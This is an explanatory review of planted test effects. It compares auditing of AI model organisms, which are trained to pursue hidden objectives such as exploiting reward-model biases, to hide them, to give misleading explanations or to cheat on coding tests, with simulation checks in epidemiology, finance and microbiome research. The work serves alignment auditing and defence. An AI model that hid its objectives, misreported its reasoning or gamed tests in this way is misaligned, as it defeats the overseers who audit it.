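|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model internals and data | Interpretability tool | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model internals and data | Interpretability tool, after cataloguing odd behaviours | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Data and model, without that tool | Prompting, then searching the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find them | over 14 | over 70 |

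The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal activity into many "features". Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the training texts that activate it most. A member of Team 1 entered a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours and went through almost 200 of the features it activated. One of these features responded most strongly to the invented documents.

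Team 3 used prefilling, which is writing the beginning of the model's response and letting the model continue. They started a pretend private note with the words "I should remember not to mention" and collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models or the Oxford study, which gave the team good search terms for the training data. Just before they could use these terms, they found an invented document by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that Claude often gives to fictional people.

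Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. The model would list all 52 biases when asked directly about the Oxford study, but the team had no reason to ask about it. Without the training data, they also could not rule out that someone had trained the model on each odd behaviour separately.

Access to the data is the most likely reason for the difference. Team 3 could have examined the model's internals but only prompted it, as Team 4 did. But the teams had different members, so this is not a controlled comparison.

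The result of three successes in four is weaker evidence than it seems. Marks and colleagues originally planned only one team with access to sparse autoencoders. One member of that team solved the game before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up, so the organisers put that person and anyone who had seen the solution into Team 1 and everyone else into Team 2. With the original teams, there would have been two successes in three. Earlier, a colleague with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 had tested the game on a prototype and failed after nine hours.

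The training data also contained an unusually direct clue, a few hundred sequences that explained the model's objective in plain English. A real model's training data may never state its objective. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this difference and draw no firm conclusions about which techniques work best.

### Eight techniques, with the answer known

After the game, the researchers tried eight auditing techniques themselves. Because they already knew the hidden objective, they often had to guess whether an auditor who didn't know it would have asked the right questions.

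| Technique | What it found |
|---|---|
| Searching the data for keywords | Works with some terms that an auditor might not think of |
| Searching the data by meaning | For Team 1's sentence, the 20th closest text was an invented document |
| Prefilling | 11% of responses to one prefill mentioned reward models or training on human feedback |
| Having the model write as someone other than the assistant | Revealed the biases in 1.2% of conversations where it also wrote the user's messages, and in 11.4% of texts about the assistant |
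| Inspecting active features | Found the biases from several different starting texts |
| Finding features that cause a behaviour | Worked, but only with settings that were not obvious in advance |
| Inspecting the marker that opens the assistant's turn | 83 features were active there over 90% of the time, and two concerned the biases |
| Adding random noise to the model's activity | Revealed the objective in under 1% of responses |

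Searching by meaning casts doubt on Team 1's success. The search compared texts using a small, unrelated language model, not the model under audit, and still found the invented documents when given Team 1's own sentence. The sparse autoencoder may therefore have only matched one text about misbehaving AI with another, without extracting anything hidden in the model.

Anthropic's summary, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gives a counterexample to the objection that the tool is just "fancy semantic search". Searching the data for an omelette recipe that oddly contains chocolate returns more recipes. But while the model writes such a recipe, features linked to reward-model biases are active. This is good evidence that the tool can find connections a text search misses. It does not show that the tool would have helped a blind auditor more than a search, since the researchers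 knew which features to look for.

A later method, *Diff Mining* (2026), looks for words that a fine-tuned model has become more likely to use. Applied to the same planted biases, it found "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of them. On Spanish text, it found names of colours, which match a held-out bias about colour words in Spanish responses.

Other researchers could not examine the original model because Anthropic had not released it. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B and published the model and its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They used the same documents but replaced the later training stages with a simpler method that trains on pairs of better- and worse-scoring responses. The new model also exploited the held-out biases.

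After this model was trained not to confess its objective, having it write as the user, or about the assistant, no longer revealed the objective. The percentages for these techniques in the table therefore depend heavily on how well the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective. A standard sparse autoencoder that had never processed the invented documents had a feature that was active wherever the model exploited a bias. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical topics, and nobody ran an auditing game to test whether blind auditors would have noticed it.

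### AuditBench and the effect of the training recipe

Testing an auditing tool on a single model cannot show whether the tool works in general or only on models built the same way, as the review series *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out. AuditBench addresses this by using four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways to plant the behaviour and two ways to train the model not to confess to it.

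Human teams can't play the same game twice, so the auditor is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It writes up to about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before it submits its guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues gave it 13 sets of tools, each including ordinary conversation. The table shows how often the agent found the behaviour with some of these sets.

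| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prompts written in bulk | 58.0% |
| Writing as the user, prompts written in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, prompts written in bulk | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

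In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside any conversation. "In bulk" means a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results at once. Steering is a white-box tool because it changes the model's internal activity, whereas the techniques above it in the table are black-box tools. Each set of tools had 896 runs, but those runs cover only 14 behaviours, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

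The agent's success rate varied widely between training recipes. Across all the sets of tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then on rewritten confessions. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest models, which had the same list of behaviours but were trained on transcripts and then with KTO.

Text completion with bulk prompts owes much of its high average success rate to the half of the models that the researchers trained on documents. Its success rate was 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of these models. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. The documents describe the behaviour, and a model trained on them can produce similar text when it continues a raw passage. The transcripts contain examples of the behaviour but no description for the model to repeat.

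Results with white-box tools followed a similar pattern. On the easiest models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On both groups trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Newer tools may not remove the difference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that did much better than earlier ones on the models trained on documents but hardly improved on the baseline for those trained on transcripts.

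Nobody knows which training recipe most resembles the way a real flaw would arise, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of models. They also warn that all of their models may be too easy to audit, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model.

### Good evidence, wrong conclusion

An auditor also has to notice and understand the evidence a tool produces. To assess the tools' output separately from the agent's use of it, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools produced useful evidence but did not make the agent more successful, a result the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

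The agent never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without bulk prompts. When the agent had prefilling, it often started the model's response with words that the model would probably have produced anyway, which reveals nothing new.

Other tools distracted the agent. Petri turns short instructions into long test conversations, many of them about sabotage, and gives the agent summaries of the strangest ones. With these summaries, the agent identified the tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using conversation alone. But its success at identifying an exaggerated concern for animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. Agents that read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering the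 models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

The agent also sometimes misread the right evidence. One planted behaviour is to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent interpreted it as flattery. Another model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

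A more capable agent might avoid many of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow. So a poor result on AuditBench does not prove that a tool produces no useful information. A success rate depends on both the tool and the agent that used it, much as the rankings of microarray methods depended on how laboratories combined the steps.

### When asking would have been enough

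The opposite mistake is to credit a white-box tool with something that ordinary prompting could have done. In one group of AuditBench models, the agent had to find a bias against AI regulation. It succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which had pointed it towards regulation as a topic. The agent did even better without looking inside the model, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs with prefilling or text completion in bulk. The autoencoder's advantage over conversation therefore does not show that the agent needed the model's internals.

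In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder. To measure what white-box tools add, they controlled how much a model reveals about itself when asked. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions about cases with ten listed properties. One task was deciding whether to buy a car, given properties such as its brand, colour and horsepower. They trained each copy to follow a randomly chosen rule that used one to four of the properties, and kept only copies that followed their rule in more than 95% of test cases.

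The models were divided into three equal groups. One group also learned to explain each decision correctly, for example "yes, because" followed by the properties that mattered. Another learned to give confident explanations that named only irrelevant properties. The third was not trained to give explanations.

The auditor was a pair of language models. It received ten of a model's decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict 90 more. In some versions it also received the model's explanations or the output of one white-box tool for the same ten cases. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, with margins of error of about two percentage points. The last row shows the results for an ordinary computer program that is given the form of the rules in advance and searches for rules that fit the ten decisions.

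| Information besides the ten decisions | No training in explanations | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (white-box) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients (white-box) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder (white-box) | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing (white-box) | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
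| None, but with the search program | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

For the models with correct explanations, relevance patching gives a gain of 6.4 percentage points over having no extra information, but asking the model to explain itself gives a gain of 8.8. A researcher who tested only these models, and only compared relevance patching with having no extra information, could wrongly see the 6.4-point gain as a success for white-box methods.

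When explanations were absent or misleading, asking no longer helped much, and misleading explanations made the auditor slightly worse. The two gradient-based methods still improved its accuracy, by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The other white-box tools gave no reliable benefit.

A gradient measures how much the model's decision would change if a part of the input changed slightly, so it directly tests whether a property matters. Relevance patching refines the same idea. Many other tools mainly detect which property the model is processing. In an analysis of the car-buying models, knowing whether a property was part of the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores. For the logit lens, which shows what a model would output if it stopped partway through its computation, knowing this explained an additional 2% of the variation, while knowing which property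 it was explained 47%.

Zhong and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much a tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I)

Here I is the conditional mutual information, measured in nats. It measures how much the tool's output reveals about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor can already learn from the new case, the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. If the tool reveals nothing new, I is zero and there is no gain. A gain of 5 percentage points requires an I of at least 0.005 nats, so even a little new information could be enough.

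However, the limit applies to an ideal auditor who makes the best possible use of everything available. A real auditor can also benefit from a tool that only draws attention to a pattern in the ten decisions. The search program receives nothing from inside the model, yet with misleading explanations it was correct in 78.5% of cases, almost the same as the 78.7% for relevance patching. Part of the apparent white-box gain may therefore come from helping a language model reason about ten examples.

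The internal information seems to be real, though. Zhong and colleagues also measured how well each method identified the properties in the rule, on a scale from 0 to 100 where both missed properties and wrongly included ones lower the score. For models without training in explanations, the auditor scored 78.4 with relevance patching and 61.6 without it, and the search program scored 68.0. Besides the right properties, the auditor also needs the exact thresholds, such as how much horsepower is enough.

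Pando is simpler than a real audit in several ways. The auditor knows which decision it has to predict and sees every relevant property by name, and the model is tiny by current standards. But the auditor cannot choose its own test cases, as a real auditor would. With random cases, no method predicted more than 61% of the decisions correctly when the rules used four properties, so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether white-box tools would help with more complicated rules.

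## Checking that the insertion worked and damaged nothing else

Zhong and colleagues kept only the Pando models that followed their planted rule in more than 95% of test cases. A check like this shows that the effect is present, but not whether the tester's software did what the tester intended or what else changed in the carrier. These problems are easy to miss because the faulty data set or model usually looks normal.

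### Treatment probabilities from the wrong patients

The *Plasmode* package from section 2 dates from 2017. CRAN, the main public package library for the statistical language R, archived it in 2021, but at least three published comparisons of methods have used it since. In *When bad adjustment looks good*, Karim read the code of version 0.1.0 and ran the part that simulates both a treatment and a yes-or-no outcome. This part should follow the Generate Treatment design from section 2, in which the computer draws each patient's treatment using that patient's propensity score.

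The program makes a copy of the cohort with the untreated patients first, and draws row numbers from this copy. But it looks up the treatment probabilities in the original order. Suppose the cohort is Ann (treated), Bob (untreated), Cat (treated) and Dan (untreated). The sorted copy is then Bob, Dan, Ann, Cat. When the program draws row 1, it simulates Bob but gives him Ann's probability of treatment. In each of the two cohorts that Karim used, only one patient was in the same row in both versions.

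One cohort was synthetic, with 4,000 people, six covariates and strong confounding, and the other was the catheter cohort. The inserted effect was zero. Karim used the AUC to measure whether treatment still depended on the covariates. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen treated patient has a higher propensity score than a randomly chosen untreated one, so 0.5 means that treatment is unrelated to the score. The table shows averages over 200 simulated data sets.

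| Cohort | Program | AUC | Apparent effect on risk without adjustment (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | As published | 0.503 | +0.5 percentage points |
| | Repaired | 0.841 | +30.4 percentage points |
| Catheter | As published | 0.496 | −0.4 percentage points |
| | Repaired | 0.757 | +1.3 percentage points |

The published program generated data without the confounding that a method was supposed to remove. Karim then compared outcome regression and weighting on the synthetic cohort, running each correctly and with half the covariates left out. With the repaired program, the correct versions were off by less than 1 percentage point and the versions with missing covariates by 10 to 11. With the published program, all four biases were within about 0.2 percentage points of each other, so a tester would have concluded that leaving out half the covariates does no harm.

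How much this matters depends on the cohort and the order of its rows. In the catheter cohort, even the repaired program produced little bias to remove, and Karim did not repeat the comparison of methods there. When Karim sorted the synthetic cohort by propensity score, 97% of patients still received another patient's probability, but it was usually close to their own, and most of the confounding survived. When the treated patients came first, the confounding changed direction.

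Nobody knows how many published results the fault has affected. Karim did not determine whether the three studies had used this part of the package.

### Three correspondences and a fourth fault

Karim argues that any simulation of this kind must preserve three correspondences. *Plasmode* 0.1.0 broke all of them, and each has its own check.

1. Row correspondence: a patient's treatment probability must come from that patient's own covariates. The tester can apply the propensity model from the real cohort to the simulated data and compare the AUCs. In the synthetic source cohort the AUC was 0.837, so 0.503 in the simulated data was a clear warning.
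2. Intervention correspondence: the outcome must depend on the treatment that the analyst sees. *Plasmode* drew a new treatment for each patient and returned it to the analyst, but generated the outcome from the treatment in the original records. The tester can detect this by fitting an outcome model that contains both. When Karim repaired the row order and inserted a log odds ratio of 0.693, the coefficient was 0.696 for the original treatment and 0.017 for the new one.
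3. Target correspondence: the reported true effect must follow from the formula that generated the outcomes. *Plasmode* reported a risk difference of 11.1 percentage points because it left out the intercept it had used, the number that sets the overall level of risk. With that intercept, the answer is 8.5. The tester can recompute the effect from the formula. Here even the recomputed figure describes the original treatment, whereas the treatment in the simulated data had almost no effect.

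The fourth fault made the overall rates too low. Karim asked for 30% of the synthetic patients to receive treatment and 30% to have the outcome, and the repaired program produced about 24% for each. Comparing the requested and achieved rates reveals this fault. But the published program, whose rows were mixed up, had treated almost exactly 30%, because one fault happened to hide the other. A correct treatment rate therefore does not show that the probabilities went to the right patients.

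Testers often insert an effect of zero, as in econometric placebo tests, but a test run only at zero would have missed two of these four faults. If the treatment has no effect, it doesn't matter which treatment the program uses to generate the outcomes, and the true risk difference is zero whatever the intercept. Testers can detect faults in the second and third correspondences only by inserting a nonzero effect.

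Karim also suggests rerunning the program on a copy of the data with the rows in a different order, which should not change the result. Shuffling the rows at random would have given a second wrong result that matched the first. The average AUC over 500 random orders of the synthetic cohort was 0.499, compared with 0.503 in the original order. Sorting the patients by treatment, with the untreated ones first, would have exposed the fault.

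### A bug in AuditBench's training data

Sheshadri and colleagues found a comparable mistake in the models they had trained with KTO, a method that uses both good and bad examples. The good examples should all have been responses by the assistant, but in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs, the good example was a message from the user. As a result, some of the models learned to finish a response and then invent the user's reply.

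After the first round of audits, the researchers had a language model search 11,060 of the investigator agent's transcripts for strange behaviour that nobody had planted. In about a fifth of the transcripts, the audited model had invented user messages, and nearly all of these transcripts came from models trained with KTO. Measuring how strongly a model shows its planted behaviour does not reveal such a fault, because a model can flatter its user and also write the user's next message. The fault affected only one of the two kinds of concealment training that AuditBench compares, so it could have distorted that comparison.

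Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

They then looked for other damage in three of the retrained models. On four instruction-following tests, these models kept an average of 95.4% of the original Llama's performance. Comparisons with the original also showed that the retrained models sometimes made up facts, such as the size of the fictional PRISM-4, or wandered off topic. The researchers consider this normal for narrow fine-tuning. Three models are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that they could have missed subtler changes.

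### Measuring the damage

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose a standard set of checks in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They argue that a model organism should show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's abilities, and otherwise respond and compute much as the original does. Tests on a badly damaged model may not show how an auditing tool would perform on a model that a company would release.

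The first check needs two rates:

behaviour rate = share of prompts with the trigger on which the model shows the behaviour

counterfactual rate = the same share after removing the trigger from the prompts

The trigger is whatever should bring out the planted behaviour. In one set of models, for example, Wang and colleagues planted a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. They required the model to choose the low dose for at least 60% of Asian patients and for at most 30% of patients in matching questions that gave another race. The second limit cannot be zero because a low dose is sometimes correct, and the original model chose it about a quarter of the time for both groups. They also planted tendencies to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women and to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients. Of the 288 models they trained directly, 105 met the requirements for the bias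 planted in them.

The two rates also matter when researchers compare training methods. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used up to seven methods to plant harmless habits in small models, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. A model that shows its habit more often may be easier to audit for that reason alone, so they adjusted the training until nearly all versions of a habit appeared at a rate within 6 percentage points of a reference version. On unrelated prompts, the models showed the habit 0.14% of the time on average and never more than 1.0%. They also left one group of submarine models out of their main results because another language model could too often guess the habit from ordinary responses.

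The remaining checks compare the trained model with the original. Wang and colleagues convert each result to a score capped at 1, where 1 means no detectable difference. They also counted how many of 11 earlier works on model organisms reported each measurement, and the last column of the table shows these counts.

| Property | Measurement | Score | Earlier works, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Behaviour rate | None | 11 |
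| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects | Trained model's accuracy ÷ original's | 4 |
| Chat quality | A language model's grades on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations | Trained model's grade ÷ original's | 0, and 4 in part |
| Reasoning | Share d of solutions to school maths problems for which a language model can tell which of the two models wrote them | 2 × (1 − d) | 1, and 1 in part |
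| Activations | Share d of words decoded from the difference in the models' internal activity that relate to the planted behaviour | 1 − d | 1, and 2 in part |

If the two models' solutions are indistinguishable, the judge is right half the time, so d is 0.5 and the score is 1. If the judge is always right, the score is 0.

In the count, AuditBench and the study by Szablewski and colleagues each get credit for only the first measurement. This is a little harsh, since the revised version of AuditBench includes the instruction-following tests, and Szablewski and colleagues checked their models for basic coherence. But neither check replaces a full comparison with the original model.

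### Re-testing released models

Wang and colleagues applied these checks to 80 of the car-buying models from Pando, all from the group without training in explanations. These models had learned their rules by imitating correct answers. Wang and colleagues also planted the same 80 rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Both versions followed their rule in at least 95% of cases. The table shows the average scores as percentages of the original Gemma model's scores.

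| Property | Released models | Retrained with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 97% | 98% |
| Chat quality | 86% | 94% |
| Reasoning | 47% | 88% |
| Activations | 99% | 99% |

The released models had kept most of their knowledge, so a knowledge test alone would have made them look undamaged. But the judge could identify their solutions to maths problems about 77% of the time, and when Wang and colleagues asked one of the models to explain a decision, it gave no reason.

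A common precaution is to mix ordinary text into the training data, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with conversations. This seems to have made things worse in the few Pando models trained on such a mixture. The judge identified 96–99% of their solutions, and chat quality fell by 19–23% with added conversations and by 37–38% with added web text. In the medical models, adding conversations made the reasoning easier to recognise in all six comparisons. The models had copied the formatting of the added text. With one collection of conversations, 11.1% of the solutions contained bullet points, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

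Wang and colleagues had more success with merging, which averages the numbers inside the two models:

merged model = (1 − q) × original model + q × trained model

The planted behaviour ranges from absent at q = 0 to full strength at q = 1. In one model with the bias about young patients, the behaviour was just as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1 but became too weak at 0.6. As q fell, accuracy on medical questions recovered from 82% to 97% of the original model's. Choosing the best value therefore requires measuring both the behaviour and the damage.

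### Damaged models and the logit lens

Wang and colleagues found that the logit lens, one of the white-box tools from Pando, tended to become more useful on the Pando models whose knowledge and chat quality improved most under retraining. One might have expected clumsily trained models to be easier to audit, because the training leaves cruder traces. Changes in the four scores together explained an additional 25% of the variation in how much the auditor's accuracy changed.

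One model bought or refused cars mainly according to brand and price. Using the logit lens on the released version, the auditor found a rule about price alone in four of five attempts, and that rule predicted 56% of the decisions. After retraining, "BMW" appeared much more prominently in the lens output when the model refused a BMW. The auditor then found a rule with both brand and price in four of five attempts and predicted 74–77% of the decisions.

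Wang and colleagues tested nine ways of finding the rule and found a robust relationship only for the logit lens. No single score was reliably related to the result on its own. So the finding does not extend to white-box tools in general.

Comparing audit results across the released models would have been misleading. Almost every auditor did better on models with more knowledge and better chat quality, but so did an auditor that saw only ten decisions and never interacted with the model, so chat quality could not have helped it. This is probably because some rules are simpler than they look. Of the 20 rules with two steps, ten gave the same decisions as a rule about a single property in all 100 cases that Wang and colleagues examined. A simple rule is easier to find, and planting it does less damage. Comparing two models with the same rule, as in the retraining experiment, removes this problem.

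Results from 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The logit lens picked up more words related to the planted habit in models that had kept more of their knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. But models trained with DPO both kept more knowledge and revealed more related words, so the training method explains most of the correlation. Another tool that describes a model's internal activity in sentences showed no such pattern.

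In the medical models, the direction depended on the bias. A tool related to the logit lens found more signs of the racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but fewer signs of the gender and age biases in models with better chat quality. Wang and colleagues also calculated 60 correlations between the five scores and the success of an investigator agent, and only one survived their correction for multiple testing. The medical results support only a weak version of their claim that a model's scores predict how much a tool will reveal, because a tester could not have known beforehand whether damage would make a tool look better or worse.

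### "Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried"

A few months earlier, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* had raised a similar alarm. It reports two to three weeks of exploratory work on AuditBench models, models trained to play characters such as a poet, and models that behave badly in general after training on narrowly harmful data. The team compared these with their original models on five measures:

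- knowledge, using MMLU
- the ability to follow precise instructions
- the tendency to refuse harmless requests
- perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary web text
- the coherence of the model's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1

Most of the models did well on the knowledge test, but many were much worse than their originals at following instructions and had higher perplexity. Almost all had less coherent preferences, and none came close to its original on every measure.

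Arcadia Alignment also found two faults by reading responses. Qwen3-14B normally writes its reasoning between special markers before it answers. The AuditBench version that defers to users did this correctly only 56% of the time, versus 100% for the original, and sometimes produced unrelated fragments of Russian or Chinese instead.

The other fault was that models trained on invented documents leaked their training text, bringing up the fictional PRISM-4 unprompted. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the model with planted flattery replied that it was PRISM-4's habit of praising people. Among 18,584 responses from the Qwen models, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. The team examined 300 of these and judged that 41% were unrelated to the prompt. About half of those also described the planted behaviour as an established fact, which reveals the flaw to the auditor.

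An AuditBench developer replied under the post that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, using a new conversation format, and that this probably explained the broken reasoning. The team had hardly used these models, and all its main results came from Llama. Another commenter had seen similar damage after training reasoning models on responses without reasoning.

This reply is a convincing defence of AuditBench's published results. But the Qwen models are public, Sheshadri and colleagues hoped others would use them, and Kane and colleagues have. The reply also doesn't explain the leaked text. The 15.2% comes from Qwen models without the usual instruction to act as PRISM-4, so it may not apply to Llama. However, as section 5 described, text completion worked unusually well on the Llama models trained on documents, which is what one would expect if they leak too.

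Another commenter called most of the other evidence weak, arguing that perplexity on web text is a poor measure for a model trained to hold conversations and that scores on the knowledge test fell only slightly. The commenter also argued that a model trained to be poetic or humorous will follow precise instructions less well, so a lower score may be part of the planted behaviour. The commenter thought the drop in preference coherence might be real, and accepted that the planted behaviours are too conspicuous for demanding audits.

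The objection about instructions is strongest for the models trained to play characters. It is weaker for a model with a secret loyalty to one country, because there is no obvious reason why that loyalty would make it ignore a word limit. Testers can allow for this difference by deciding in advance which abilities the planted behaviour should affect.

A third reply came from researchers who had found similar leaks in many public model organisms besides AuditBench's. Their method collects a model's continuations of short text openings and ranks them by how much more likely they are under that model than under a trusted reference model. They reported that an auditor with this tool found AuditBench's planted behaviours 73% of the time on average, a higher rate than with any other tool tested so far. They expect that a genuinely deceptive model would not leak like this, so a tool's success on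 leaking models may be little evidence of how well it would work on a deceptive one.

### A checklist for both fields

The same questions apply to simulated patients and planted models, but the checks differ. Both Wang and colleagues and Arcadia Alignment warn against training models just to score well on their measures, because a model could pass every test and still be unrealistic.

| What to establish | Simulated patients | Planted AI model |
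|---|---|---|
| The effect is in the finished material | Insert a non-zero effect and fit an outcome model with both the original and the simulated treatment | Count how often the model shows the behaviour on new prompts with the trigger |
| It is absent where it should be | Insert an effect of zero and confirm that a correct method finds none | Remove only the trigger and count again |
| The data reached the right place | Compare the AUC of the propensity model in the real and simulated data | Read training examples in their final form and check who is speaking |
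| The recorded answer is correct | Recompute the true effect from the formula that generated the outcomes | Check whether a simpler rule describes the behaviour equally well |
| Nothing else has changed | Compare the requested and achieved rates of treatment and outcome | Compare abilities and reasoning with the original model's, and search transcripts for oddities and leaked training text |
| Irrelevant choices make no difference | Rerun with the rows sorted by treatment as well as shuffled | Train again with a different random seed |

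## When the inserted signal is simpler than the real one

A planted effect can be a poor substitute for a real one even when it is the right size and leaves its carrier undamaged. Brown and Warner added the same 1% to every share in a sample, but real news rarely moves every company's price by the same amount. Researchers have found similar simplifications in tests on gut bacteria and on AI models. In all three fields, a more realistic signal changed which methods looked good.

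### News that moves some shares more than others

When several companies adopt the same takeover defence, the news may matter a great deal to one in the middle of a takeover fight and hardly at all to one whose managers own most of the shares. Returns on the day of the event are then more spread out than usual, and financial economists call the extra spread event-induced variance. In several studies of real events, the standard deviation of returns on the event day was 1.2 to 1.5 times its usual value, and in a study of share buybacks it was more than 3.5 times.

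The traditional tests use earlier trading days to estimate how much the average excess return varies by chance. In Brown and Warner's data, the average of 50 shares had a standard deviation of about 0.38%, so a two-sided test would flag an effect if the average was more than 0.74% (1.96 standard deviations) from zero. If an event raises some prices and lowers others, with an average effect of zero, and doubles the variance of each share's return, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.54%. The average will then be more than 0.74% from zero about 17% of the time instead of 5%.

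Boehmer, Musumeci and Poulsen (1991), in *Event-study methodology under conditions of event-induced variance*, repeated Brown and Warner's experiment using real returns in 250 samples of 50 shares, but drew a separate added return for each share from a normal distribution. When the added returns averaged zero and doubled each share's variance, the traditional test gave false alarms in 20.8% of samples.

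A more refined test first divides each return by the share's usual standard deviation, so that volatile shares don't dominate the result. When the event added the same amount of variance to every share, this test did even worse, with false alarms in 32% of samples. For a share with a normally steady price, the extra movement is very large compared with its usual standard deviation.

Boehmer and colleagues compared six tests, and all six had about the right false-alarm rate without the extra variance. Three of them fail when an event affects companies differently, but a tester who only added constants could not have discovered this. Brown and Warner warned about this problem in 1985, but their main experiments did not measure it.

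The corrected test that Boehmer and colleagues proposed takes the spread from the event day itself:

1. Divide each company's excess return on the event day by that company's usual standard deviation. (The full formula also allows for the uncertainty of the predicted return.)
2. Divide the average of these standardised returns by its standard error, which comes from how much they differ between companies on that day.

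test ratio = average standardised return × √N ÷ s

Here N is the number of companies and s is the standard deviation of their standardised returns. This is an invented example with six companies:

| Company | Excess return on the day | Usual standard deviation | Standardised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8.0% | 2% | +4.0 |
| B | −2.0% | 2% | −1.0 |
| C | +3.5% | 1% | +3.5 |
| D | −4.5% | 3% | −1.5 |
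| E | +5.0% | 2% | +2.5 |
| F | −0.5% | 1% | −0.5 |

The six standardised returns average 1.17 and have a standard deviation of 2.44, so the standard error of the average is about 1.0 and the ratio of the average to its standard error is 1.2. The older test assumes that standardised returns have a standard deviation of 1, as they do on an ordinary day. Under that assumption, the standard error is 1 ÷ √6, or 0.41, and the ratio is 2.9, which looks like a clear effect. Three prices rose and three fell, which is weak evidence that the event raises prices on average.

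In the simulations, the corrected test had about the right false-alarm rate with or without the extra variance. It was also more sensitive than the traditional test. When the added returns averaged 1% and doubled each share's variance, the corrected test detected the effect in 70.1% of samples, compared with 61.6% for the traditional test.

### Companies that react together

Boehmer and colleagues made the effect sizes realistic but drew each company's effect independently. They also tried giving all 50 shares the same event date, which made little difference. In a footnote, they cautioned that companies affected by the same real event may be more alike than randomly chosen ones, for example because they are in the same industry.

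In *Event-Study Methodology*, Kolari and Pynnönen drew all their shares from one industry, electronic equipment. After they removed market-wide movements, the average correlation between two companies' returns was only 0.033. But with no effect added, the corrected test from 1991 still gave false alarms in 24.4% of samples of 50 companies. Such a small correlation matters here because 50 companies form 1,225 pairs.

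Their remedy multiplies the test ratio by a factor that depends on the average correlation r:

factor = √((1 − r) ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r))

With 50 companies and a correlation of 0.033, the factor is 0.61, so a ratio of 2.5 shrinks to 1.5. This adjustment brought the false-alarm rate down to 5.6%. But the test is less sensitive than the earlier figures suggest. When Kolari and Pynnönen added 1% to every share's return, the new version of the test detected it in 35.6% of samples, and in 15.2% when the event also tripled the variance.

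The remedy estimates the correlation from ordinary trading days and assumes that the event doesn't change it. *Tests for Abnormal Returns in the Presence of Event-Induced Cross-Sectional Correlation* questions this assumption too. It documents correlation caused by the events themselves in US share returns from the 2008 collapse of Bear Stearns and bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers.

### Implanting a disease into healthy gut samples

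To study gut bacteria, researchers sequence the DNA in stool samples and count how many reads belong to each species. They then test which species are more or less common in patients than in healthy people. Studies comparing statistical tests for this purpose had made conflicting recommendations. In *A realistic benchmark for differential abundance testing and confounder adjustment* (2024), Wirbel, Essex and colleagues suspected that unrealistic simulated data were partly responsible.

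They reran the simulation programs from earlier comparisons and trained a machine-learning classifier to distinguish the simulated samples from real ones. It did so almost perfectly for nearly every program. Wirbel and colleagues therefore left the real samples mostly as they were and implanted a disease effect:

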